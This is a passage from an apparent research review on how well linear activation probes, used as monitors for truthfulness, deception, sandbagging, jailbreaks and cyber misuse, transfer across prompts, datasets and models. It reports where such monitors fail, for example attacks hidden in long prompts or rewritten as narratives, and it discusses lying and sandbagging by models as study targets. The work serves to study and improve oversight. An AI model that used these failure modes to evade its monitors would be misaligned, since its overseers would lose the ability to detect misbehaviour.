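Presentation can also change how well the model itself distinguishes true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, rearranged their word order or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each version, so a poorly fitting old probe could not explain a lower score. The AUROC still fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. A fixed probe that fails on misspelled prompts may therefore not have learned a shortcut. Retraining it on those prompts helps show whether the failure comes from the probe or from the model.

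Changes that reverse the label in a known way are useful because the correct result is clear in advance. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, held-out AUROC was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, while probes from the middle layers did well. A developer could not have used the held-out scores to choose between these layers.

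A designed test covers only the differences that somebody thought to vary. In Kishore's simulated example, three language models rated the same 120 texts using four versions of the instructions. Averaged over models and versions, the ratings had a coefficient of 0.93. But the simulation made every model rate longer texts higher, and because all the models shared this bias, the analysis counted it as part of the signal. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the ratings with human ones and checked specifically for length.

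Travelling-subject studies are less exposed to this problem. When a person is scanned on a second scanner, everything that differs about that scanner affects the scan, including settings that nobody recorded, whereas a rewritten prompt differs from the original only in ways its author chose or introduced by accident.

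## Applying a probe to a different model

Rewriting a prompt changes the values in an activation vector, but each entry keeps its role in the model's computation. In a different model, every entry may have a different role. The vectors may also differ in length. Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 entries per vector and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so a probe for one can't take the other's vectors as input.

### Activations without shared coordinates

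A probe may not work on a different model even if the two models' activations have the same length. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that rotating the activations between a language model's blocks doesn't change its output, as long as the weights that read and write those activations are rotated to match. The same model can therefore have infinitely many versions that give identical answers from different activations.

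Rotating the two-coordinate example by 90 degrees would move the concept c to the second entry and put −a, the reversed artefact, in the first. A probe that reads only the first entry would then drop from 84.1 to 2.3 percent accuracy on the source data. Rotating the probe's weights the same way would restore every score exactly, but that requires knowing the rotation.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small model with 512 entries per vector, that differed only in the random seed used for training. The rotations that best matched one version's activations to another's were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. A random rotation in 512 dimensions usually leaves a probe's weight vector within 5 degrees of a right angle to the direction that would work. McCann tested sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features,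 rather than probes. They did worse than a constant guess on another version's activations, but after a single fitted rotation they worked almost as well as on their own version's activations.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves a more encouraging result for the final layer. Under mild conditions, if two models have final-layer activation vectors of the same length and give identical output scores, an invertible linear map converts one model's final-layer activations into the other's. Models from different developers do not give identical outputs, so how well such a map works between them has to be tested experimentally.

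A probe is easier to apply to a successor trained from the original model's weights. The successor inherits the original model's coordinates, so a developer can apply the old probe directly.

### Successors of one base model

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training the base on reasoning written by its stronger R1 model. The training data was XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share alarming words, and Tsatsos tested the probes on types of prompt absent from that data. The table gives the angle between the base model's and the successor's directions from the average safe prompt to the average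 unsafe one.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Change, distilled | Angle | Change, instruction-tuned | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, an independent set of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The XSTest results don't rule out small losses. The 95 percent interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow because the training folds overlap.

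A turn of 35 degrees sounds as if it should do more damage. If the direction between the class averages turns by an angle θ away from the probe's weight vector, the probe registers only cos θ of the gap between them, or 82 percent at 35 degrees. AUROC falls by less than that. When both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread,

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the gap in standard deviations. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930, so d is 2.09. Reducing d to 82 percent gives 1.71 and an AUROC of 0.886, about 4 points lower.

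That loss is relative to a new probe, and the old probe can still be as accurate as it was on the base model. Suppose the class averages differ by 2 along c, as before, and further training adds a difference of 1.4 along a new entry that the probe ignores. The direction between the averages turns by 35 degrees, but the old probe still reads c and is right 84.1 percent of the time, as before. A new probe that used both entries would be right 88.9 percent of the time.

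Tsatsos's results partly fit this picture. In all eight cases, a probe trained on the successor scored higher than the original probe had on the base model. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the available gap, compared with the 82 to 86 percent predicted from the angles, so part of the turn may have been in directions that don't affect their output. This is weak evidence from four families, and the instruction-tuned models did not consistently exceed the prediction.

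The angle is a poor warning sign in any case, because distillation rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts. Tsatsos tested 38 of these, built from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

The probes' mistakes also carried over. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts, and at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of the alarming prompts. Since AUROC had barely changed, the extra false alarms probably come from a general rise in scores, which a new threshold could correct. But the probes already tended to score alarming wording as harmful on the base models, and a developer who checked only that AUROC had barely changed after the update would not notice this.

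Some model updates damage probes more than others. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of 840 tests. Fine-tuning with small add-on matrices, a common way to customise a model, lowered it by that much in 43 to 54 percent of tests, depending on the method, and left about 14 percent of the probes with an AUROC below 0.70.

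Stability also depended on the property being probed. Across all updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57 percent of tests, compared with 8 percent for probes trained on XSTest. Tsatsos used XSTest, the benchmark on which Duan's probes were most stable, so probes for other properties might not survive distillation as well. Some of Duan's fine-tuning also taught the models to remove personal information, which may have changed the activations that the personal-information probes read.

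In most of these failures, the information was still present in the activations but had moved. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old. In a follow-up, this method recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, or brought AUROC above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair.

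### Translating between separately trained models

Researchers use similar maps between models that never shared weights, a technique called model stitching. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the same text through two models, A and B, and fitted a matrix P and a vector q so that

activation in A ≈ P · (activation in B) + q

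They fitted a second map in the other direction at the same time, and penalised the maps when applying one after the other did not recover the original activations. A probe trained on A can then score B's translated activations. Because the map is linear apart from the constant q, the map and the probe together form a new linear probe on B. Fitting the map requires no labels.

Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70m and applied in this way to the larger Pythia-160m was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself. The translation did lose information, because Pythia-70m's error in predicting the next token was 17 percent higher than normal when it continued its computation from translated activations. The probes evidently didn't need most of what was lost. But the two models come from one family and were trained on the same text, which should make translation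 easier.

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) fitted more flexible maps between seven models from three families. After translation, probes that detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions had average AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.69, which is better than guessing but too low for most monitoring. The method also needs a separate map for each ordered pair of models, so seven models need 42 maps.

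Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map at all. They describe each prompt by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed set of other prompts, called anchors:

1. Choose the anchors from the source dataset (300 in the trivia experiments).
2. Run them through both models. For each anchor, join the activation vectors from every layer into one long vector and store it.
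3. For each new prompt, build the same kind of long vector and compute its angle to every anchor's vector. This gives 300 numbers, whatever the model's width or depth.
4. Train a probe on these numbers in the source model, using labelled prompts.
5. Compute the same 300 numbers in the target model and apply the probe unchanged.

A rotation preserves the angles between vectors, so the method removes the kind of difference that McCann found. A general linear map can change those angles by stretching some directions more than others, so the method is not guaranteed to work for every pair of models.

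Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, so Bakker and Louizos could also try a raw probe on this pair. On trivia questions, its AUROC averaged 48.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, with one result as low as 19.6. The anchor method raised the average to 94.0. Probes trained and tested on the same model averaged 96.6 across the study's six models.

These averages combine two tasks, predicting which option the model will choose and predicting which option is correct. Probes predict the model's choice nearly perfectly with or without a change of model. For predicting the correct option, the published figures average 88.7 after transfer between Llama and Mistral, compared with 93.4 for same-model probes.

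Even this may overstate what carries over. If a model usually answers correctly, a probe can predict the correct option by detecting which letter the model is about to write. With two options, a rule that copied the model's choice would have an AUROC about equal to the model's accuracy. The table compares that accuracy with the anchored probes' AUROCs, averaged over the six models.

| Question set (two options) | Model's accuracy, % | Same-model probe | Transferred probe |
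|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 95.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| MMLU | 87.4 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.8 | 89.1 | 72.5 |

On TruthfulQA, the same-model probes must have used something beyond the model's choice, and most of that advantage disappeared in transfer. Across 36 combinations of target model and question set, the target model's accuracy and the transferred probes' AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.976. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8 percent of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, and probes from other models averaged an AUROC of 46.4 on it, although its own probe worked well. Bakker and Louizos conclude that transfer may be less reliable when the target model is weak at the task. Testing the probes only on questions that the target model gets wrong would help show whether they detect the truth or the model's choice.

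The other tasks don't have this ambiguity. Transferred probes that predicted whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct had an AUROC of 78.0, compared with 81.8 for same-model probes. But on GPT-OSS-20B, a model outside the original group, they scored 52.4, while a probe trained on that model scored about 78.5. For unsafe replies, transfer lowered AUROC from 94.9 to 86.4 on one dataset and from 87.5 to 83.6 on another. With the false alarm rate held at 10 percent, the share of unsafe replies caught fell further, from 82.0 to 63.5 percent on the first dataset and from 65.9 to 53.0 percent on the second.

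### When probes of several models agree

A developer without labels for a new model might compare its probe with the probes of other models and trust the verdicts they share. How much this helps depends on how often the probes make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that two probes both accept as

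p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each probe accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose half of all claims are true, and each probe accepts 90 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. When one probe accepts a claim, it is wrong 10 percent of the time. When both accept it, they are wrong 1.2 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 4.0 percent of the time if ρ is 0.28 for both true and false claims.

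Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.28 for difference-of-averages probes on 15 models from five families. Two such probes both accepted 9.1 percent of false claims, compared with the 5.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. When the more accurate probe of a pair was wrong, the other disagreed with it only about 40 percent of the time.

Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed the share of false claims that both probes accepted, which was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With logistic regression, the share was 8.4 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. A developer would therefore gain more from using accurate probes than from mixing model families.

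Checking for contradictions finds only some of the errors that probes share. If two probes both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share at least one error, and we can detect this without labels. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so we can't distinguish them from correct answers without labels. On three of the datasets, contradictions revealed between 5 and 39 percent of the shared errors.

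Both probes in each pair also learned from the same labelled examples. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation by only 0.04 for logistic regression and not at all for the other probes, but both halves contain the same shortcuts. Agreement between models therefore can't replace testing on other prompts. In the two-coordinate example, probes of a hundred different models could all learn c + 2a from the source dataset. On the swapped target, they would mostly agree with one another and be wrong 91 percent of the time. Something close to this happened with the deception probes trained on role-play, which ranked the sandbagging responses the wrong way round in all five models.

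### Changing the model and the prompts together

Each design supports a claim about a different range of models. Tsatsos's results support reusing a harmful-request probe, with a new threshold, on successors made from these bases by the same methods. They are weaker evidence for reusing it on other bases, because only four families were tested. Even if those families were a random sample, four successes out of four would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a probe still working in only 47 percent of families. A stitch supports a claim about one pair of models, on text like the text used to fit it. The anchor method can support a claim about models that were not used to build the probe, but because it failed on GPT-OSS-20B, a developer still needs some labelled examples from each new model.

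Researchers rarely change the model and the prompts in the same test, though a real deployment often changes both. Bakker and Louizos did both, so the loss from each change alone can be compared with the loss from the two together. The table gives AUROCs for anchored probes on a 0 to 100 scale, averaged over datasets where there were several. Where the model changed, the source probe was the one from the other models that had transferred best.

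| Task | Neither changed | New model | New dataset | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option in trivia | 93.7 | 89.6 | 87.0 | 86.1 |
| Unsafe replies | 91.2 | 85.0 | 77.9 | 72.4 |
| Correct maths solution | 81.8 | 78.0 | 75.3 | 70.5 |

Changing the dataset lowered scores more than changing the model did in all three tasks. In the maths row, the new dataset may also be harder or easier than the old one, but in the other two rows each dataset served as both source and target. Individual scores also varied widely around the averages. When both the model and the dataset changed, probes for unsafe replies scored 65.1 going from a curated set of prompts to real conversations with a chatbot, and 79.6 in the opposite direction.

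## What explains a failed transfer and what improves it

A probe that fails on a new dataset may have missed a signal that the model's activations contain. Researchers have tried several ways of finding that signal, mostly by changing what the probe is trained on. These methods can raise the probe's score on the new data. They might also let the developer predict that score, which matters more for a claim about prompts that nobody has labelled.

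### One probe for ten domains

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far probes of Llama-3.3-70B transfer between different kinds of truth and lying. They assembled true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical judgements. Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the statements. They also included three datasets of scenarios that Apollo Research had used, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging.

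The last two datasets contain less familiar kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, the team asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model dropped its first answer to agree with the user, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest reply to the same question and biography, but with the user favouring the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then breaks the expectation of dishonesty, so they labelled it a lie.

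Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 in five-fold cross-validation within each of the ten domains. Probes trained on one type of truth also worked well on the other four and on some of Apollo Research's scenarios, but they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, which is less surprising because true statements were labeled as lies in its training data.

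A difference in labels probably doesn't explain the failure on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions the model had first answered correctly. The sycophantic answers were then false and the honest ones true, so a detector of falsehood should have worked, but the results hardly changed. The format could still be responsible, since a reply that picks an option letter after a long prompt is very different from a simple statement of fact.

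The team then trained one probe on all ten domains together, and it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single domain. So even when a probe fails to transfer between two datasets, some other direction may still work on both. Likewise, in the two-coordinate example, the concept entry c works on every target, but a probe trained on the source alone learns c + 2a.

The joint probe's success is still a random-split result, because its test folds came from the same ten domains as its training data. The probe also might not use anything the domains share. Suppose one entry of the activation vector separates lies from honest answers in the first dataset and stays constant in the second, while another entry does the reverse. A probe that adds the two entries works on both datasets but may be useless on a third.

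Ying and colleagues raise the possibility that the general direction is a sum of domain-specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. This could explain an odd result with Llama-3.1-8B. Adding most of the domain-specific directions to its activations slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while adding the general direction slightly weakened it.

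Successful transfer can be misread in a similar way. The team erased from the activations everything that a linear probe could use to predict one type of truth. Probes trained on the other types still perfectly separated true from false statements of the type they were trained on, but some no longer transferred to domains where they had worked before. A probe that transfers well can therefore depend on information that only some of the domains share.

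Joint training clearly helps on the domains it includes, but the evidence is mixed for domains it leaves out. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 percent in accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly across tasks. But Azizian and colleagues' probes, trained on six question sets, still did poorly on a seventh. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new types of deception. The joint probe's own scores don't measure that risk, but a developer with many datasets can at least leave each one out of training in turn and test on it.

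Transfer also depends on the version of the model. Probes trained on the truth types other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B Llama model, but 0.62 in the chat version, which the developer had trained further, and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. In two pairs of Qwen models, a similar gap appeared only when the team used a much stronger penalty on large weights, so the finding is less general than it appears from the Llama results. Still, a developer should repeat a transfer test after further training, even if neither dataset has changed.

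### A formula that needs the target's labels

Ying and colleagues argue that cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two probes' weights, is a misleading guide to whether each probe will work on the other's dataset. It gives every entry of the activation vector equal importance, but the vectors have 8,192 entries and vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions. Two probes can differ greatly along the remaining directions with almost no effect on their scores.

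Their alternative is the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A is the weight vector of the source probe, w_B is that of a probe trained on the target, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Across pairs of datasets, this number explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for the plain cosine. The probe for definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, even though its plain cosine with the probe for empirical facts was close to zero. The nearly unrelated weight vectors that Azizian and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that a model represents truth separately for each task.

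The Mahalanobis cosine equals the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the target dataset. Probe A gives an activation vector x the score w_A·x + b_A, and probe B gives it w_B·x + b_B. Over the target dataset, the covariance of these scores is w_Aᵀ Σ w_B, and their variances are w_Aᵀ Σ w_A and w_Bᵀ Σ w_B. The constants b_A and b_B don't affect these quantities. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the Mahalanobis cosine.

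Probe B learned from the target's labels and separates them almost perfectly, so its scores are nearly a substitute for the labels. Correlating A's scores with B's then measures much the same thing as A's AUROC. To see how closely the two should agree, suppose that B's scores equal the labels, the classes are the same size, and A's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in each class. If the correlation is r, then

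AUROC = Φ(r√2 / √(1 − r²))

Correlations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give AUROCs of 0.50, 0.64, 0.79 and 0.95, which lie nearly on a straight line. This simple model therefore reproduces most of the linear trend that Ying and colleagues found and left to future work to explain theoretically. They also found R² values of at least 0.95 in simulations with five kinds of data distribution, as expected if the two quantities are nearly equivalent.

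So the Mahalanobis cosine accounts for transfer after the fact but doesn't predict it. Anyone with enough target labels to train probe B could use them to measure A's AUROC directly. Unlabelled target prompts are enough to estimate Σ but not w_B, and replacing B with a second probe trained on source data would measure only whether two source probes agree. A low cosine also doesn't show why transfer failed.

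### Choosing the directions a probe may use

Ying and colleagues found their general direction by training on every domain. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, by Daniel Yoo and Adrians Skapars, tests whether a probe trained on one dataset transfers better when it can use only part of the information in the activations. Yoo and Skapars trained on the role-play dataset, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

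Yoo and Skapars computed the principal components of the source activations. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the first 100 and tried different ways of choosing among them. The table gives AUROCs on two of the three target datasets.

| Method | Use of target labels | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source probe, full activations | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
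| Source probe, components picked by a language model | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source probe, components picked by greedy search | To pick components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target probe, all 100 components | To fit weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The greedy search repeatedly added whichever component most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, while fitting the weights on source data alone. With about 15 components, the resulting probe nearly matched the target-trained probe on insider trading and came fairly close on sandbagging. Role-play data can therefore provide useful probe weights if something else is used to exclude the unhelpful directions.

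The version without target data used a language model to rate the components. For each component, the model was given the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would carry over to other settings. No component scored above 6, so Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. This closed 78 percent of the gap between the ordinary source probe and the greedy one on insider trading, and 25 percent on sandbagging. The shares of the gap between the ordinary source probe and the target-trained probe were 76 and 21 percent.

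The judge's choice seems to matter, because using the 19 components with the most variance, or only the 81 the judge did not choose, did much worse on both datasets. On the third target, a second insider-trading set, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 and selection made little difference. The gain of 0.056 on sandbagging is also small compared with the variation between set-ups, since the probes in the August 2026 test had reversed the ranking on the same pair of datasets.

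This method can improve transfer without any target data, at least for one model and one source. But it can't be used to predict which targets will have poor transfer. The judge's ratings were identical for both targets, yet the same 19 components scored 0.881 on one and 0.662 on the other.

### Prompts aimed at one kind of deception

A developer who knows what kind of deception to expect can design the training data around it. Natarajan and colleagues measured how much different training choices affect the performance of deception probes. In 2,000 probes of Gemma-2-9B, the wording of the instructions to be honest or deceptive explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer and 2.5 percent for the set of factual statements. The figure for instructions was almost the same in Llama-3.3-70B.

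Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The result is equally consistent with the probes detecting the wording of the instructions, because such probes would also change whenever the instructions did. Valentin Noël's 36 framings had produced such changes in probes for test awareness.

When the team chose a single pair of instructions using 150 labelled examples from three of the ten datasets, the average AUROC rose only from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset afterwards gave 0.797. Most of the potential gain therefore depends on matching the instructions to the dataset.

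To test whether a developer could match a probe to a type of deception in advance, Natarajan and colleagues created artificial test sets for 16 types, such as bluffing and evasion. The matching probe beat the default probe on 12 of the 16 sets. It ranked among the best three on eight, compared with about three expected from random matching. This is real but modest evidence for matching, because several of the sets were easy for many of the probes. Like the training data, the sets also used a prompt that told the model directly to deceive in a particular way, whereas real deception may not come with a named type.

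Even a small number of labelled target examples helped in choosing instructions. When the team picked the best instructions on half of a real dataset, the same instructions ranked first on the other half in 45 percent of trials, compared with about 6 percent by chance. But even the best instructions could produce a poor detector. For one of the MASK datasets, they raised AUROC from 0.374 to only 0.697, and for sandbagging the best reached 0.657. Knowing the type of deception can help a developer choose among probes, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen probe will be good enough.

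### Training with a handful of positive examples

The most direct remedy is to train on data from the target, but examples of serious misbehaviour may be rare there. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared using an equal number of negatives with using all available negatives, which numbered 1,750 in a collection of spam and ordinary emails and 340 in the MASK honesty benchmark.

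The extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best types of probe by 0.045 on email and 0.055 on MASK, measured on further examples from the same dataset. On text-message spam, which the email probes had never seen, AUROC rose by only 0.012, and the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false alarm rate fell by 3 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures got slightly worse on text messages. Extra negatives from one source can evidently improve a probe on that source without making it more general.

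Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more positive examples in the style of the real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Increasing the number by a factor of 10 or 20 made performance worse, and the probes seemed to be learning the style of the generated text.

This approach suits a developer who has found a few real cases in the traffic to be monitored, but the developer learns little about how many other cases the probe will miss. If a probe catches all ten positives withheld from training, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Withholding them would also leave nothing to train on, which is why Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation set in their main experiments.

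### Probes in production

Several companies now run probes as a first check that takes little compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the monitored model, and added almost no compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring with probes as the first layer.

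Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report error rates for each change of data they considered important. They trained probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then set each probe's threshold on short prompts. The table gives the percentages of cyberattack requests that each of four probes missed and of ordinary long prompts that it flagged.

| Test data | Linear, averaged | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | Rolling attention |
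|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 26.3 |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1 | 87.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | 47.6 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 42.5 |
| Ordinary long prompts (flagged) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages over all their tokens. The prompts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, mostly harmless computer code, so a short attack barely affects the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but this did not fix the problem. The rolling version averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so the surrounding text does not dilute a harmful passage. Training on long prompts worked about equally well but required 22 times the resources.

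Taking the maximum also gives a probe more chances to raise a false alarm. One variant, which took the highest score from each of 20 learned detectors, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts. The rolling probe avoided this problem but still missed more than 40 percent of attacks written as narratives. Improving the architecture fixed a failure whose cause the team understood, but it did not make the probe robust to every change.

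Validation scores were an imperfect guide to performance on the test sets. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. A probe from another starting point often did much better on the test sets, but identifying it required the test labels.

A cascade can correct some of a probe's errors by sending the cases the probe is uncertain about to a language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8 percent of prompts onward, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. A cascade only helps if the probe is uncertain when it is wrong. If averaging has diluted an attack until it scores like ordinary code, the cascade will not send it to the language model.

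In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report that their probe's false-positive rate at one fixed threshold varied between sources. The probe, built for Reflection AI's Beam model, keeps a running memory of the conversation and was trained on more than a million labelled passages. They set the threshold to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation sessions. On harmless test sessions from the same four sources as the training data, the probe flagged 5.4 percent overall. The rate ranged from 2.5 percent on conversations generated by Reflection AI's own automated attacker to 19.3 percent on a set from the security company Gray Swan, though the latter figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 points. On deployment data, the largest source, the rate was 6.9 percent.

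At the same threshold, the probe raised fewer false alarms on an outside collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, flagging 0.56 percent of them. On isolated requests from a public cybersecurity benchmark, it caught 78.7 percent of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7 percent of the harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues found that performance was still improving at a million training passages, but deployment data remained harder than their synthetic conversations. They leave transfer to other deployed systems as an open question.

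Both teams know these error rates because they labelled examples from each kind of target. New attackers can choose prompts outside the labelled sets. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam and estimated that the probe would have cut the attack success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. The attacking system had never received feedback from the probe, so the replay doesn't show how many attacks would succeed once attackers adapted to it.

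## Which brain-imaging tests carry over to probes

The table matches the parts of the brain-imaging problem with their counterparts for probes and shows which tests carry over.

| Brain imaging | Probes | Test | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Dataset | Leave out each one in turn | Yes, if datasets that share a template or an author stay together |
| Scanner and settings | Template, wording, length, extraction settings | Group the data by the suspected artefact | Yes, and researchers can also vary the artefact themselves |
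| People recruited | Kinds of lie, attack or request included | Match groups, or measure distance from the training group | Partly, because nobody knows the population of prompts |
| Travelling subject | One task in many framings | Compare scores for the same content | Yes, and more cheaply, unless the framing changes the property |
| Harmonisation | Erasing dataset identity from activations | Retrain a classifier to identify the source | The check does; the correction is safe only if source and label are unrelated |
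| New scanner | New model | Apply the classifier unchanged | Only to successors of the same model |

Leaving out whole datasets is the test that carries over most directly to probes. Medical statisticians call the same procedure internal-external cross-validation, and the units they leave out are hospitals or studies. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* adds that researchers can adjust the model's constant term for a new population if they know how common the outcome is there. A company rarely knows what share of its chatbot's traffic consists of attacks, so it usually needs labelled examples to reset a probe's threshold.

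### Keeping the content fixed

Probe researchers gain most from the travelling-subject design. Yamashita and colleagues needed hundreds of scanning sessions, partly because repeated scans of one person vary so much. But a language model returns the same activations for the same prompt, apart from rounding differences. Researchers can also put every request into every framing.

Researchers can also apply a framing to harmful requests as easily as to harmless ones, whereas the travelling subjects in the brain-imaging studies were all healthy. This lets them check whether the framing shifts the probe's scores by the same amount for both classes. If it does, a new threshold restores the probe's accuracy within that framing. If it raises the scores of harmless requests more than those of harmful ones, the classes overlap more and no threshold will fully restore accuracy.

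*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) kept the conversation fixed and changed whether it contained a lie. Two fine-tuned models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but one of them did have it and was therefore lying. With a threshold set on other data, the probe flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials. A classifier that read only the text could not have told them apart. The probe may have detected other differences between the two models. Still, brain imaging has no comparable way to change the diagnosis while keeping everything visible the same.

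Harmonisation carries over less well. For probes, it would mean removing from the activations whatever identifies the dataset. In the two-coordinate example, each class had its own template, so the direction that separates the templates, c + 2a, also separates the classes. Removing it leaves only 2c − a, which averages zero in both classes, and accuracy on the source falls from 98.7 to 50 percent. If researchers first write both classes in both templates, the templates differ only along a. Removing the a coordinate then leaves the concept c, and a probe that reads c is 84.1 percent accurate on every target. Researchers therefore need to use the fixed-content design first, to learn which differences are safe to remove.

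A new scanner still measures the same brain regions, but a new model's activations may share no coordinates with the old model's. Brain imaging therefore offers no test that can be used unchanged when the model changes. For this reason, researchers turned to methods such as comparing each prompt with a set of anchors.

### When a new wording changes the property

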